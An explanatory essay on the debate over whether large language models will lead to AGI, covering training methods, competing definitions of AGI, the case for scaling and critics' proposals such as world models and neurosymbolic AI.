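# Why disagreement about AI risk persists: the dispute over whether large language models lead to AGI

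## What language models are, how they are scaled, and what counts as AGI

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, trained first to predict text and then to answer questions, reason and use tools. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on LLMs. Several of the companies behind them openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive work, and people who study AI disagree widely about how dangerous it would be. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute had worried and sceptical forecasters debate the risk. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation) by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics.

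Part of the disagreement is a technical dispute over whether today's LLMs are an early form of AGI that more computing power will complete, or whether AGI needs added parts or a different learning algorithm altogether. Forecasters call a question a "crux" if its answer would change someone's view on a larger question, so the same question can be a crux for one person but not another. For example, if learning that LLMs had hit a ceiling would lower Anna's estimate of catastrophe from 20% to 2%, the ceiling is a crux for her. It isn't a crux for Ben if his estimate would stay at 0.12% either way, however much he and Anna disagree about LLMs. The same answer can also move people in opposite directions. Someone who doubts that LLMs will lead to AGI may worry less because AGI then looks remote. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, doubts that LLMs will ever become AGI but worries more, because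 he expects AGI to arrive suddenly and to need very little computing power.

### From raw text to a working agent

An invented software bug can illustrate what goes into a current model. An online shop sells vouchers that last a year, and its code calculates the expiry date by adding one to the year. For a voucher sold on 29 February 2028, the result is 29 February 2029, which does not exist, so the program stops with an error. A customer writes in to complain that the checkout is broken.

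Pretraining comes first. As the careers charity 80,000 Hours explains in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, the developer gives the network text with a piece missing, and the network uses its numerical parameters to predict that piece. The training program compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the parameters to improve the network's predictions. It repeats this over trillions of pieces of data. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about dates, leap years and broken checkouts, but it responds to the customer's message by continuing the document. It may equally produce a correct fix, a second complaint from another customer, or a forum reply telling the first one to try a different browser.

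Reinforcement learning (RL) strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. In the older form, people compare outputs and training shifts the model towards the ones they prefer. A model trained this way treats the complaint as a request and offers a repair. The newer form uses verifiable rewards: the model writes out a chain of reasoning, a program checks the final answer, and training reinforces the chains that led to correct answers. For code, the program can run automatic tests. A model with this training is much more likely to work through the voucher code line by line and check what the date variable holds on 29 February. The method depends on good pretraining, since a model that never reaches a right answer gives the training nothing to reinforce, and according to 80,000 Hours it did not seem to work before 2023. The gains since then have been large. GPT-4 did only slightly better than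 guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions. In 2024 OpenAI applied RL to a later base model to make o1, which scored 70%, about the level of people with PhDs in the relevant field.

A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so a model that repairs the voucher code keeps no record of the repair in its parameters. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), notes that many current systems learn only during training or "in-context", from the text they are given.

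Developers can also scale inference compute, the computation a trained model uses while working on a task. With more of it, the model can rule out a time-zone error, identify that the shop must choose between 28 February and 1 March, or attempt a repair ten times and keep the version that most attempts produce. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on coding problems kept rising as its thinking time increased a hundredfold.

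Scaffolding is the software around the model that gives it tools, notes, memory files, repeated attempts and sometimes other agents to work with. It runs a loop in which the model makes a plan, uses a tool, reads the result and revises the plan. With scaffolding, the model can open the shop's real code, set a test clock to 29 February, watch the crash happen, change the line, run the tests, and find the same mistake in the gift-card module. Even a small error rate per step can make a long job likely to fail. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, a twenty-step job succeeds about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰); at 99% per step, the figure is 82%. This is one reason agents can seem useless one year and useful the next.

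ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives an unusually clean measurement of how much the last two stages matter. ARC Prize, a non-profit, builds small games that come with no instructions, so the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. It ran GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, in two different scaffolds (it calls them harnesses), with the same parameters in both. In the plain harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, 17.5% at the low setting for reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum, so more reasoning did not always raise the score. The other harness preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long histories, and Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every effort setting. A good part of what looked like a limit of the model apparently came from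 the plain harness repeatedly discarding its reasoning.

Researchers differ on which of those scores should count as the model's. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because the parts are hard to separate and nobody deploys the model alone. They concede that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator. ARC Prize reports both results but believes that a future AGI should succeed with the plain harness.

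Scaling now means increasing any of these four things, not only the size of the network. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that computation per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Multiplied together, these make "effective compute" grow roughly elevenfold a year, which they round down to tenfold. Reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024 and now, according to 80,000 Hours, uses most of it.

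### Already AGI, AGI with more scale, AGI with changes

People who say that LLMs "are the path to AGI" may mean any of three claims, and evidence for one often gives little support to the others.

One view is that current models are already AGI. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of LLMs, fairly replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The computer scientists Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter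 Norvig had made a more careful version of the claim in 2023, arguing that generality is what matters in AGI and that the chatbots of that year were general enough to qualify.

A different claim is that LLMs will become AGI through scaling, with the same methods closing the remaining gaps given more compute and more engineering. Because this is a forecast, a model's failure at some task today counts against the claim only if the failure persists as compute increases.

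The third possibility is that AGI will descend from LLMs with changes, such as a way for the parameters to go on learning after release. This could be true even if scaling alone falls short. 80,000 Hours extrapolates existing trends but also expects at least one new driver of progress by 2030, pointing to research on the models' inability to learn from small amounts of data or to keep updating their parameters. Whether such a driver would count as more scaling or a change of design depends partly on definitions, and people can switch between the two claims without noticing. Byrnes complains that many safety researchers do this. When asked directly, they agree that AI methods may change before superintelligence (AI that works things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every domain), but they answer every other question as though no change were coming. His impression as an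 insider, not based on a survey, is that probably over 95% of the field see LLMs as on a smooth path to superintelligence.

Fixed parameters are a serious objection to calling today's models AGI if the definition requires lasting learning, but they don't count against the idea that AGI will be an LLM with lasting learning added. Some people who say AGI is here reply that the raw intelligence exists and only the right scaffolding is missing. Benjamin Todd answers in *Do we already have AGI?* (early 2026) that some of the gaps look like gaps in raw skill, and that we don't have AGI yet if nobody has built the scaffolding.

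### Four definitions and today's models

The claim about the present depends heavily on the definition of AGI. Of the four definitions compared here, the one used by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the strictest on breadth. LEAP is a standing survey of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and forecasters, and its definition appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Byrnes offers a single feat as an example of what an AGI could do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapts the tests that psychologists use on people. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single threshold with a series of levels, of which "Competent AGI" is the closest to common usage.

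| Definition | What a system must do | Human yardstick | Models in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP panel | Outperform on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost | 90th-percentile professional | Fail |
| Byrnes | Write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help | People who build companies | Fail |
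| Hendrycks and colleagues | Score 100% across ten cognitive abilities, worth 10% each | Well-educated adult | Fail on lasting memory; last published score 57%, for GPT-5 |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent" level | Perform well on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Median skilled adult | Arguable |

The LEAP test is hard to pass mainly because of the word "every", since AI fails if it stays mediocre in even one profession. Today's models fail in many. In September 2026, according to 80,000 Hours, they could complete software tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability, while most office jobs involve projects of weeks or years, other people, and goals that nobody has written down. The cost limit also matters, because heavy spending on inference compute can produce results long before they become affordable. When LEAP surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, the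 median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and, if so, expected it in 2050. Brockman welcomed the AGI era four months later, but this conflicts with the forecast less than it seems to, because he was not using LEAP's definition and apparently was not using any other.

Byrnes's test is hard to game, and it measures what current models are worst at, keeping a large project on course without someone assigning each task. Byrnes expects that LLMs will never pass, whatever scaffolding or further training they get. But companies take years to grow, so a system would pass only long after it had the ability. A capable system could also fail for lack of permission. Morris and colleagues argue that a definition of AGI should depend on what a system could do, because requiring real deployment brings in legal and social obstacles unrelated to intelligence.

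On the AGI score devised by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-4 got 27% and GPT-5 got 57%. GPT-5's total includes the full 10% for mathematics, where the standard is an educated adult who can do some calculus. AI has since solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, but this cannot raise the score any further. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information from recent experience and keep it, and no system can exceed 90% while that stays at zero. The project's page gives figures only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so any total for current models is a guess, though their vision and reasoning scores have surely risen. Memory files might earn some of the missing 10%, but Hendrycks and colleagues designed their tests to look for the underlying ability and are wary of workarounds.

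On the DeepMind ladder, "Emerging" means equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human, "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, and "Expert" means at least the 90th. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 "Emerging" and said that no public system had reached "Competent". Todd still agreed in early 2026, listing things models did worse than almost anyone: organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, running a vending machine while customers try to cheat it, and getting through a children's Pokémon game. The list is becoming outdated, as Claude Fable 5 has since finished a Pokémon game in 50 hours from the screen images alone, roughly a human pace. There is now a decent case that the best models are "Competent" at tasks a skilled person finishes within a day, but no such case for tasks that take a month, and the definition does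 not specify how much weight each kind should get. Burnell and colleagues want to replace such judgements with measurement by comparing systems with a representative sample of adults on ten mental faculties, but they found large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

GPT-6 Astra was AGI in September 2026 by the standard of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, possibly AGI on the DeepMind ladder, and clearly not AGI by the standards of LEAP or Byrnes. The consultancy Forrester, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, declared that Astra narrowly met a definition the firm had published a year earlier, which accepts work within a specific domain under close supervision. OpenAI's charter has a much stricter definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues match it to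 "Exceptional", two rungs above "Competent". ARC Prize defines AGI by how efficiently a system picks up new skills. Astra needed fewer moves than the median human on 96% of the levels in ARC Prize's games, but ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI because the games are closed environments with fixed rules. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* showed three companies' models above 97%.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. A typical graduate would do well on Hendrycks and colleagues' test but fail LEAP's badly, since nobody is in the top tenth of every office profession. An AI that built a billion-dollar company alone would pass Byrnes's test but could still lose marks on Hendrycks and colleagues' test if it couldn't keep a musical beat, which is part of the hearing component.

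The threshold that matters for risk may come before any of these. Todd would rather ask when AI can automate AI research, since that could speed up everything after it. A system able to do this might still fail all four tests. In early 2026, Todd put the chance of such a system before 2029 at about 25%.

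## The view that current models are early AGI and scaling will complete them

People who hold this view think the hardest part of building AGI is already done. They believe today's models have general intelligence in a weak and uneven form, and that more compute, data and engineering will supply what is missing.

### The case that general intelligence is already here

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), expect people to look back on the chatbots of 2023 as the first examples of AGI, just as they now regard the ENIAC of 1945 as the first general-purpose electronic computer. The ENIAC was slow, unreliable and hard to use, but its operators could program it with loops and conditions, and so apply it to problems that earlier machines couldn't handle. Morris and colleagues noted at the time that other experts credited the 2023 chatbots with only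 "sparks" of AGI.

Earlier AI programs each did one job. MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, dealt only with bacterial infections, and Deep Blue only played chess. LLMs cover any topic that people write about online, in dozens of languages, and many also handle images and sound. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig emphasize that LLMs can follow instructions for tasks nobody trained them on. Suppose the staff of the voucher shop invent a set of complaint codes one morning and paste three sorted complaints into a chatbot. The chatbot will usually sort a fourth correctly, even though the codes did not exist when its training ended.

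Their claim covers information tasks that humans can do, that someone can pose and answer in ordinary language, and on which performance is measurable. The last condition narrows the claim considerably, because it excludes tasks where success is hard to define, which are still the ones models do worst.

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science, made the case again in a *Nature* comment in February 2026. They start from a common definition of general intelligence, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". According to Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they look for breadth (ability in many domains) and depth (strong performance within each). They reject the common demands that a general intelligence be perfect, master every task, work like a human brain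 or outdo humans. No person is perfect or can do everything, so they think it unfair to expect this of a machine.

They then weigh the evidence in tiers. The lowest requires adequate conversation, which models had clearly achieved. In a test reported in March 2025, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, far more often than they picked the actual humans. The expert tier requires achievements such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the four academics believe that models have reached this too. They do not claim that models have reached the superhuman tier, which requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, though AI's later results in mathematics make it look attainable in that field.

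Chen and colleagues judge models as people judge each other, by what they say and do rather than by their inner workings. Philosophers disputed several of Chen and colleagues' replies to critics in the discussion under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous.

| Objection | Reply by Chen and colleagues | Answer from the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Models confidently make things up | People have false memories and biases too | A human expert can usually tell you where their knowledge is thin |
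| Models have no body | Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech | Some human cognitive tasks involve movement, so the original definition includes them |
| Models don't set their own goals | An oracle that speaks only when asked would still be intelligent | Forming goals in new situations may be part of what makes intelligence general |
| Models need far more data than children | A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a year | The gap is so large that children probably learn in a different way |
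| Models have no model of the world | Being able to answer "what if" questions is enough | This ignores John Searle's argument that a system could answer correctly without understanding |

The reply about bodies is fairly convincing for office work, the focus of most definitions of AGI. The chess comparison is weaker because it works only for a skill that someone has finished learning. A worker has to keep learning, so slow learning is a gap in ability.

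The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that good output can't prove intelligence. In principle, an enormous look-up table could hold a good reply to every possible message, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Maudlin also thinks it reasonable to draw different conclusions from the same answers depending on whether a human or a machine gave them. The thought experiment matters little for questions of risk, since a machine that did the work of a thousand engineers would change the world whether or not we called it intelligent. But his point about evidence does matter. A person who passes a law exam can usually do many related things that the exam didn't test. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig concede that this inference is much less safe for a model, because developers often tune its training to the type of question on the test.

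### Whether uneven ability counts as generality

A system that can win mathematics medals but can't be trusted to get a bathroom decorated has a very odd mix of abilities by human standards. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would score systems on many dimensions instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict, so a low mark for one ability doesn't cancel the others. David Duffy, a commenter on Daily Nous, compares the gaps in models' abilities to neurological deficits. People with Korsakoff's syndrome have great trouble forming new memories, but we don't say they lack general intelligence.

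This seems right if "general" means broad. But many definitions of AGI are about doing jobs, and someone with severe Korsakoff's syndrome would struggle to hold most jobs. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply to the *Nature* comment, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from discussing general intelligence into discussing AGI. The philosopher Daniel Story similarly complains that they define the target by what humans can do, then call it human-centred bias when a critic names something humans can do and models can't.

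A system can fit one meaning without fitting the other because a single gap can make many other abilities useless. An AI account manager might earn an excellent overall score because it writes well, negotiates well and knows the product perfectly, but if it forgets what it promised each client last month, the company can't leave it in charge of the accounts.

The ENIAC comparison suggests that only engineering remains. Mathematics supports this for computers, because any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. ENIAC's successors therefore mostly needed more speed and memory. Nobody has proved anything similar for intelligence. Kenny Easwaran, another philosopher in the discussion, doubts that Alan Turing, who developed the idea of a universal computer, would have extended it to intelligence.

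Agüera y Arcas and Norvig cite a result that a neural network can approximate any function a computer can compute, as accurately as you like. This is a good answer to critics who say that neural networks are incapable of general intelligence in theory. But the result shows only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them with the data and compute available.

Agüera y Arcas has maintained his position since 2023. According to MIT's Poggio Lab, he argues in a 2025 book that intelligence is a form of prediction, which could run on any material, and that LLMs are really intelligent rather than imitating intelligence. Someone could accept all of this and still expect the gaps in current models to last for decades.

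### The case that more of the same will close the gaps

80,000 Hours bases its forecast on the four drivers described earlier (pretraining, reinforcement learning, inference compute and scaffolding) and argues that each can produce further gains. GPT-2, released in 2019, tended to lose its thread after two paragraphs or so. GPT-4 was trained with about 300,000 times as much effective compute, and on current trends developers could repeat that increase by around 2028.

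With the other drivers, models can produce some of the training data for their successors. A model can attempt 100,000 mathematics problems, a program can discard the wrong answers, and the next model can train on the correct ones. Developers can also let a model think for a long time and then train its successor to give the same answers immediately. When an agent completes a task, the record of how it did so also becomes training data.

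When one driver of AI progress slows, researchers look for another. Many people thought progress was stalling in 2024, just as reinforcement learning on reasoning began to work. 80,000 Hours counts a new driver every year or two, and a more fundamental advance, such as deep learning, about every ten years.

This argument is weakest for work that has no quick test of success. 80,000 Hours concedes that models could become superhuman at coding and mathematics but stay poor at vague, long-running projects, because reinforcement learning has no clear answer to reward. It offers several replies:

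- Skills can carry over. OpenAI's o1 improved at legal reasoning, apparently without specific training for it.
- Judging a business plan is easier than writing one, so a model can grade attempts and supply a rough reward.
- METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can complete, found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its collection.

Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds, complained in January 2026 that AI's work looked insightful for a few sentences and was garbage after that. In May he said that AI agents were doing in hours or days what people with master's degrees and doctorates in finance usually did in weeks or months. This evidence shows that models are improving at messy tasks, but from a lower base, and similar rates of progress don't guarantee that they will master those tasks before compute growth slows.

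### The bitter lesson and its author's doubts

Many people who expect scaling to work also appeal to history. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argues that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computing power have beaten methods built on human knowledge. In his account, researchers repeatedly build what they know into a program, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and eventually a rival approach wins by using much more computation for search (trying out many possibilities) or learning.

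In chess, researchers spent years encoding human understanding of the game, and in 1997 a machine relying on massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Deep learning, which used even less human knowledge and more computation, later beat those statistical methods.

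Defenders of LLMs take the lesson as a warning against adding hand-designed modules for logic or common sense. Chess experts also thought that brute force was missing something essential, and it still won, even though they were right that people didn't play that way.

But Sutton doubts that the lesson favors LLMs. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that LLMs use massive computation but also build in lots of human knowledge, since they learn from what people wrote. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, just as systems that learned from computation overtook those built on human expertise. This is consistent with the end of his original essay, where he asked for agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

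Patel replied that learning from human text could be the starting point for learning from experience. Models trained this way had already won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that a model can have a real goal in mathematics, but said that the physical world is different because a model has to learn how it works by acting in it. He also said that starting from human knowledge is not necessarily a mistake, but that it always has been in practice because researchers get locked into it.

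The history of Go partly supports each of them. AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and became much stronger, but AlphaGo had already passed the best humans despite starting from imitation. Similarly, LLMs could reach AGI before something else replaces them, in which case Sutton would be right that they will be replaced but wrong that they are a dead end. The analogy is limited, though, because Go has a perfect simulator and a clear winner, and a task like founding a company has neither.

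### What failed predictions about LLMs can support

Defenders of LLMs often point out that critics have repeatedly named something the models would never do, only for a model to do it soon afterwards. The best-known case is from 2022, when Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave the example that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this and that even a future "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within months GPT-3.5 could say fairly consistently what would happen to the object, and GPT-4 did so easily.

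In 2012 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing AI with Winograd schemas, sentences in which changing one word changes what a pronoun refers to. In "the ladder didn't reach the window because it was too high", "it" is the window, but if "high" is replaced with "short", "it" is the ladder. Levesque argued that simple tricks wouldn't be enough to pass, so success would suggest real understanding. By 2023, GPT-4 could solve them.

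In September 2023 a writer for the online magazine Mind Matters (2023) admitted to a failed prediction. The writer had believed that AI would never be capable of inference to the best explanation, and in 2021 had thought the case for this was ironclad. Then GPT-4 did well at choosing the better of two explanations. Colleagues reasonably objected that this wasn't the full skill, since choosing between two explanations is easier than thinking of one.

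Some predictions about timing have also been too cautious. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy said that AI agents were slop and would take another decade to work. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Even 80,000 Hours forecast in August 2025 that AI would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI had saturated the benchmark by September 2026.

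These cases are good evidence against concluding that no LLM will ever do something because we can't see how text could teach it. They are weaker evidence that every remaining gap will close. People remember the predictions that failed spectacularly, but nobody keeps a full list of the limits that critics named and that models still have, such as the lack of lasting memory.

Models can be very likely to overcome the next limit but much less likely to overcome all the remaining ones, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose critics have named ten limits and models have overcome all ten. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way of estimating chances from a past record, gives an 11 in 12 chance (92%) that they will overcome the next. If eight more limits remain, the chance that they will overcome all eight is 11 in 19 (58%). Even 58% is generous, because the calculation treats the remaining limits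 as no harder than the first ten.

The record also doesn't show that scaling alone closed the gaps. Models learned to answer doctoral-level science questions, for example, through a new use of reinforcement learning. So the history supports the view that researchers will find a way past each limit at least as well as it supports the view that existing methods are enough.

Optimists also have a poor record. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, a reply to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, Marcus (2023) recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky apparently thought in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in one summer. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced in September 2023 that AGI had been "achieved internally", but he took it back within hours and may have meant it as a joke.

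Defenders have two good replies. First, a critic who calls a limit fundamental should name a test in advance and accept the result. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig object to critics who also insist that AGI must be built in a particular way, because passing a well-designed test would answer the criticism however the system works. Second, LLMs may not need to overcome every limit themselves. If they became good enough to automate AI research, they could help find whatever was still missing. The second reply makes the forecast easier to defend, but it also changes the claim to one that LLMs will lead to AGI, possibly by inventing something that is no longer an LLM.

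### How likely defenders think it is

Few careful defenders treat the LLM route as certain. In a widely discussed comment under *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives it about a 65% chance. The comment is identifiable as his because it refers to *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (Greenblatt, 2025) as "my post".

The 65% is the probability that, if AGI arrives before 2035, LLMs basically scale to AGI or to the full automation of AI research. This includes reinforcement learning on long tasks, as long as training starts from an LLM. Someone who accepts this figure and gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving before 2035 should put 39% on AGI from LLMs by then, 21% on AGI by another route and 40% on no AGI.

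Greenblatt said his view was not very well considered, but he found it hard to imagine going above 90% or below 30%. His estimate for superintelligence made basically by scaling LLMs was much lower, at around 30%. So even someone who thinks LLMs are the most likely route to AGI may expect superintelligence to come from something else. He made these estimates in June 2025, before most of the progress in coding and mathematics described here.

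80,000 Hours very roughly estimates that, without a major pause, there is a 40% chance of AI with transformative effects within the next few years, a 30% chance of a slower path that gets there before 2036, and a 30% chance of other outcomes. It says that spending, chip production and the number of researchers can't keep growing at today's rates much beyond 2030. If models are still poor at messy, long-running work when that growth slows, it says, extrapolating the trend will no longer be a good reason to expect AGI soon. It expects to find out between about 2028 and 2032.

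## The view that language models need other components

Many critics of the scaling forecast think LLMs are useful and that AGI may well contain one, but they deny that a network trained to predict text would be enough on its own. Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus and François Chollet have each named a missing part and described how it would work, but they disagree about which part it is. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander says LeCun thinks the first AGIs may use deep learning but not LLMs, while Marcus expects them to combine deep learning with something else.

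### LeCun: predicting what an action will do

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is now pursuing his alternative at a new company, AMI Labs, with $1.03 billion behind it, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The plan goes back to his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which divides an intelligent system into parts:

- Perception turns images, sound and touch into an estimate of the current state of the world.
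- The world model predicts how that state would change after a given action.
- The cost module scores each predicted state. Engineers give it some fixed preferences, such as avoiding damage, and a trainable critic learns to estimate costs that will only arrive later.
- Memory stores past and predicted states along with their costs.
- The actor proposes sequences of actions and looks for the one with the lowest predicted cost.

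A further part, the configurator, adjusts the others to the task at hand.

Suppose a robot has to put a glass on a crowded table. The actor proposes a spot near the edge, the world model predicts that someone's elbow will knock the glass off, and the cost module gives that outcome a bad score. The actor then proposes a spot by the wall instead, so the robot avoids the mistake without having to break a glass first. In *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese survey of world models, Jiang (蒋, 2026) traces this idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that the mind carries a small model of reality and uses it to try out actions in advance. LeCun says he can't imagine a real agent that can't foresee the consequences of its actions.

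Yann LeCun has several arguments that text can't supply an understanding of the physical world, one of which compares quantities of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and if the eyes send the brain roughly 2 megabytes a second, the child has received about 10¹⁴ bytes. That is about as much as all the text used to train a large LLM, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. The comparison shows that text isn't the only rich source of data, but it is weaker evidence that text is insufficient than it seems, because most of what the eyes send is repetition and children born blind still develop normal intelligence.

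Another argument is that errors compound in text just as they do over the steps of a long job. An LLM writes one piece of text at a time, and if each piece has a 0.1% chance of containing a mistake that ruins the answer, an answer of 2,000 pieces would be correct only 14% of the time. This assumes that the model can't recover from such mistakes, which turned out to be wrong. Reasoning models now write much longer chains of text than this and often reach the right answer, because they can notice a mistake and go back.

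LeCun's training method is more original than either argument. A system could learn about the world by predicting the next frame of a video, but it would waste most of its effort on details nobody can predict, like the exact movement of every leaf on a tree. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts a summary instead. An encoder *E* turns the current scene *x* and the later scene *y* into lists of numbers, and a predictor *P* tries to work out the second list from the first list and the action *a*. Training reduces the error

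‖*P*(*E*(*x*), *a*) − *E*(*y*)‖²

so the encoder can drop the leaves and keep the position of the glass. There is one obvious way to cheat: if the encoder gives every scene the same numbers, the error is zero and the system has learned nothing. JEPA designs therefore need an extra rule that keeps the lists varied.

The newest version is *LeWAM*, by Randall Balestriero (2026), who has worked with LeCun on JEPA. It prevents the cheat by making the lists follow a bell-curve distribution that spreads equally in every direction. It also learns to propose actions at the same time as it learns to predict their results. Compared with earlier JEPAs, it planned 32 times faster and raised the success rate from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks that involve a lot of physical contact, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on tasks with many steps. These are big improvements in a few narrow control tasks, but they don't show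 that the approach can do what LLMs do, or that LLMs would fail at these tasks.

It is also unclear how much a world model has to include. According to Jiang, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complains that the term has become a label for everything current AI lacks, and says nobody knows whether an internal picture of physical reality would produce general intelligence. Mitchell does think LLMs are bad at reasoning about space. In a 2024 study, researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions from New York taxi rides. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to take a detour, which suggests it had learned common routes but not a proper map.

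### Language models in control of a robot

If LeCun is right, LLMs should do worst at physical tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test from November in which LLMs controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. The test covered ten household and light industrial tasks. For each task, the model had five practice attempts and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

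GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked the robot to its goal every time. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and none finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

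Results on real robots are similarly mixed but improving rapidly. The robotics company XDOF has a two-armed robot attempt 16 tasks, 30 times each. QbitAI (量子位) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that Astra's average success rate rose from 19.6% to 41.2% in the two months between GPT-6 and GPT-6.2. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt. Earlier models had failed to spread out the T-shirt in all 143 attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks LLMs first and second on the company's index of robot skills, ahead of every system designed specifically to control robots.

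This is hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs are a dead end for physical work. It doesn't show that text is enough, since these models also train on images. They may also need help with movement. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, found that LLMs mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly but can complete real tasks when they supervise a separate controller that already handles movement. LeCun's supporters could reasonably point out that an LLM combined with a controller is a system with more than one component.

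### Marcus: rules that hold for every case

Marcus has made much the same criticism of neural networks since the 1990s. In one early experiment, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. When he gave it 1111, it tended to output 1110. A person sees the rule "output equals input", which contains a variable and works for any number. The network had learned each digit separately, and for the last digit it had learned to output 0.

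Marcus thinks LLMs have a much larger version of this problem. They do well near their training examples but become unreliable further away, and they make up facts because they have no separate record of facts to check. He proposes neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic components, meaning explicit rules, variables, databases and logic. In the voucher shop, an LLM would read the customer's complaint and guess that a date caused the crash, and a calendar program would check whether 29 February 2029 exists. The calendar program is right for every year, including years nobody has written about.

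AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, combines a language model with a symbolic engine. The engine deduces everything it can from a geometry problem. If that doesn't solve the problem, the language model adds a point or line to the diagram, and the engine tries again. On 30 olympiad problems, the engine alone solved 14 and the combination solved 25. GPT-4 alone solved none. But about 18 months later, in July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by reasoning in ordinary language, without a symbolic engine.

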